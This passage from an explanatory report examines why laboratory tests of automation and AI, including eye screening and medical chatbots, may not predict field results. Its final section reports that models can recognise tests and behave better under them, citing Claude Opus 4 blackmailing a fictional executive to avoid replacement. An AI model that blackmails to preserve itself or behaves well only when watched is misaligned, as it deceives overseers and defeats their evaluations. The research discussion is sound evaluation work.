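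Frequent failures help keep laboratory participants alert, which undermines the premise that the same causes operate in the field. An operator who caught a mistake an hour ago knows that mistakes happen and what they look like, but one who has seen nothing wrong for 20 days may have stopped looking. Vigilance measured when failures are frequent is therefore weak evidence of vigilance when they are rare.

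Rarity alone can make people miss things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Signal detection theory shows how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose an operator can distinguish faulty cases from sound ones with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and reports a fault only when it is more likely than not. If a proportion p of cases are faulty, the share of faults the operator catches is

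Φ(d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p)/d′)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. With faults in 10 percent of cases, the operator catches 46 percent of them. With faults in 0.1 percent of cases, the operator catches 0.7 percent, because nearly every suspicion is now more likely to be a false alarm.

Operators may not behave like this if a missed fault could kill someone. If they treat a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm, the catch rate at 99.9 percent reliability recovers to 44 percent. To predict the catch rate in the field, testers would need to know how operators there weigh misses against false alarms, and that is hard to learn from an experiment with nothing at stake.

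Running the experiment at the real failure rate is rarely practical. Testers would need about 20,000 cases, or 400 days of one operator's work, to observe 20 failures. Airport security services use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. A military unit could plant faults in the same way. But planting one fault every ten days, when a real one occurs every 20, makes faults three times as common, which may raise the vigilance that testers want to measure. If it does, the unit would have a good reason to keep planting faults after the trial.

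### What counts as an automation failure

Failures in experiments also tend to be simpler than failures in service. The control-room dispute was partly about whether a stuck valve counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson propose a broader classification for use in experiments. In an elementary failure, the machine loses a function, as when the supply vehicle's driving model crashes and the vehicle stops. In a systemic failure, the automation works as designed but has bad data or is outside the conditions it was designed for, as when mud on a sensor makes water look like gravel. In an interaction breakdown, the design misleads the operator, as when the vehicle switches to a faster driving mode without a clear signal. A separate category covers human and organisational slips, such as inadequate training.

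Operators may notice a stopped vehicle at once but miss a muddy sensor. If drivers caught 95 percent of elementary failures and 20 percent of systemic ones, and four in five failures in convoys were systemic, they would catch 35 percent of failures in the field. An experiment with only elementary failures would report 95 percent. This is another reason to doubt that the same causes operate in the laboratory and the field. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures in published driving experiments and found only two studies that had used a systemic one.

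Most experiments also make failures occur at random, so participants can learn how often the system fails but not when. In the field, failures tend to occur in particular conditions, such as standing water, which experienced operators can learn to recognise. Experimental results may therefore understate how well operators can predict failures.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, agrees that failures in complex systems are hard to attribute, but doubts that safety research needs a classification to make progress. Chiou warns that labels can steer blame after an accident, towards the technology if the label is "automation failure" and towards the operator if it is "human performance challenges". Neither label does much to hold an organisation accountable for a problem it already knew about.

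The categories also overlap. Operators who don't understand a system may have had too little training, or the display may have prevented them from learning on the job. Chiou would allow several labels for one failure, so that the people responsible for training and those responsible for the display have to solve the problem together. Chiou thinks that, used this way, the classification could help testers identify hazards even if researchers never agree on it.

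Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the main problem is what the crew can see. Drawing on aviation cases, Mumaw says the interface should show what the automation is doing, what its goal is, whether it is close to its limits, whether its data are valid and how to intervene.

It makes sense to include several kinds of failure in a trial. Drivers probably care less about the cause of a failure than about whether the screen reveals it, but testers have to cause failures to check the screen, and a display that reveals a dead sensor may show nothing unusual when a muddy one sends false readings. When the classification appeared, there was no evidence that people respond differently to its categories, so the gap between 95 and 20 percent in the example is an assumption that such trials could test.

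### Google's eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too few eye specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google developed a model that detects the damage in photographs of the eye. On stored photographs, it performed about as well as specialists, with an accuracy above 90 percent.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then studied the tool in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that they could not darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21 percent) as too poor to grade. Under the original rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections made patients wait longer. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, because a referral could mean a long journey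 to a hospital.

If the model graded 95 percent of the accepted images correctly, only 75 percent of all images received a correct grade. The model was skilled at grading, but two of the premises failed. Many of the clinics' photographs lacked the quality the model depended on, so the causes behind the laboratory result were not fully present. Slow connections and distant hospitals then cancelled part of the benefit.

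The team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone sent the patient to a hospital. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a larger study of the tool, which analyzed 7,651 patients in Thai primary care. The tool detected 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 percent for the specialists who checked the images. So the tool could work in ordinary clinics, though the study did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

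### Chatbots and medical decisions

In a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested a similar step from model to user. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use either one of three chatbots or any source they would normally use at home.

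| Relevant condition identified | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Compared with chatbot users, people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups chose the right response about equally often, and chatbot users did so in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases.

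The table shows two separate problems. Users often left out symptoms, so the models had less information. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with only partial information. Users also failed to pick out the relevant suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 percent were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than they would have at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

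Tests without human participants did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on relevant exam questions while its users scored below 20. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 percent of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. Testers who use simulated operators to save money should first check them against real ones.

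The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users. The model alone received a complete written description, which no patient provides, so its score of about 95 percent was not a realistic target for them. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a violent headache might describe it more fully, or less coherently. The study is itself a laboratory result, and its models date from 2024. Even so, it is good evidence against the premise that the same causes operate in the laboratory and in use, because the models' scores depended on complete information that users did not supply.

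Newer studies come closer to real patients, but they measure different things. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests usually start after somebody has put the patient's problem into words, which doctors do by taking a history. In an older study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

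OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. The researchers used 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions, so this is again a score for the system alone, and results with real users could be better or worse.

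*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot in Google's health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got a basic chatbot and others a more structured one. Clinicians rated conversations with the structured version as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and its users more often felt prepared. These results come from the conversations and a survey straight afterwards, so they don't show whether the appointments went better.

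*Directional AI Advice* (2026) examined the effects of a chatbot on medical consultations. The researchers randomised access to the chatbot but left its use optional. Physicians found that patients who had prepared with AI described their symptoms more clearly but were less likely to follow medical advice. Not following advice could spare patients unnecessary treatment or lead them to refuse treatment they need. No test of the chatbot alone would have revealed this change in patients' behaviour.

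None of these newer studies repeats the Oxford comparison. Current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but only a new trial with users would show how much of the gap remains. AI has improved results where the images are standardised and the users are trained, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

### Drift and updates

A test result can go out of date because of drift, which is a change after testing in the cases a system meets or in what the right answers are. For example, the supply vehicle's overall success rate of 90 percent assumed that one run in ten went through water. The vehicle succeeds on 10 percent of those runs and 99 percent of the others. If a wet spring raises the share of runs through water to three in ten, the overall rate falls to 72 percent, even though the software has not changed.

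Testers can prepare for this kind of drift by reporting results for each condition separately. The expected success rate is then

Σ (share of field runs in a condition × success rate in that condition)

which an analyst can recalculate whenever the mix changes. The formula assumes that the vehicle still performs as it did within each condition, and it can't cover a condition that nobody tested, such as ice.

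Drift is hard to detect in a very reliable system. Suppose reliability falls from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, which doubles the failure rate. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an analyst would have to check roughly 9,000 cases. At 50 cases a day, that is 180 days of one operator's work. Pooling records from many operators would shorten the wait.

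An update can change a system abruptly. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. On one set of questions, about whether a number is prime, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent. A test of the March version would have been a poor guide to the product in June. Drift and updates both undermine the premise that the same causes operate in the laboratory and the field, because either the field or the system has changed since the test.

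*Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research, recommends testing a system throughout its life. It identifies an organisational obstacle, which is that military contractors are usually responsible for a system's performance only until the military fields it. A military department or another contractor then takes over. This arrangement suits a finished product better than a system that keeps changing.

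### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can distinguish a test from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Humans scored 0.92.

There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the belief changed the behaviour, since the runs may have differed in other ways. More direct evidence came later that year, when Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and misbehaviour increased in some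 cases. Newer models have since replaced these models, but testers have no reason to assume that the newer ones are worse at recognising tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the runs it treats as real use and in none of those it treats as a test. If it treats 80 percent of test runs as tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in 1 percent of test runs, a fifth of the rate in real use. Repeating the same test would make the 1 percent estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 5 percent. The assumption that the same causes operate in the laboratory and the field fails here, because the signs of a test that produced the good behaviour are missing in the field. Operators who learned to trust the model during the trial would also have a mistaken understanding of how it behaves.

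Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for systems that behave differently when tested. Their software recognised official emissions tests and controlled pollution fully only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Engineers programmed the cars to do this deliberately, whereas a language model can learn in training to tell tests from ordinary use. Testers can still apply the same check to a model by comparing its behaviour in trials with records of the same kind of task in ordinary use.

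### Which claims a laboratory can support

A tester choosing between two designs needs only the direction of a laboratory effect to hold in the field. A claim about a rate in the field also depends on the mix of conditions, how and how often the system fails, and what operators stand to lose.

| Claim | Laboratory support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One design is better than another | Good if the difference is large | Large effects seldom reverse in the field |
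| The system or its display has a fault | Good | One clear case can justify a repair |
| A particular cause can produce an effect | Good | Researchers can change one thing at a time |
| A design will save a stated amount of time | Weak | Direction carries over better than size |
| Operators will catch a stated share of rare failures | Weak | Frequent failures keep participants alert |
| The accident rate will be below a stated level | Poor | The rate depends on field conditions and needs very many cases |
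| Operators will still trust the system appropriately after months | Poor | Most experiments last minutes or hours, and systems change |
| Operators will behave the same way under real stakes | Poor | Participants know that a mistake won't hurt anyone |
| An AI agent will behave as it did in the test | Poor if it can recognise tests | Its good behaviour may depend on being tested |
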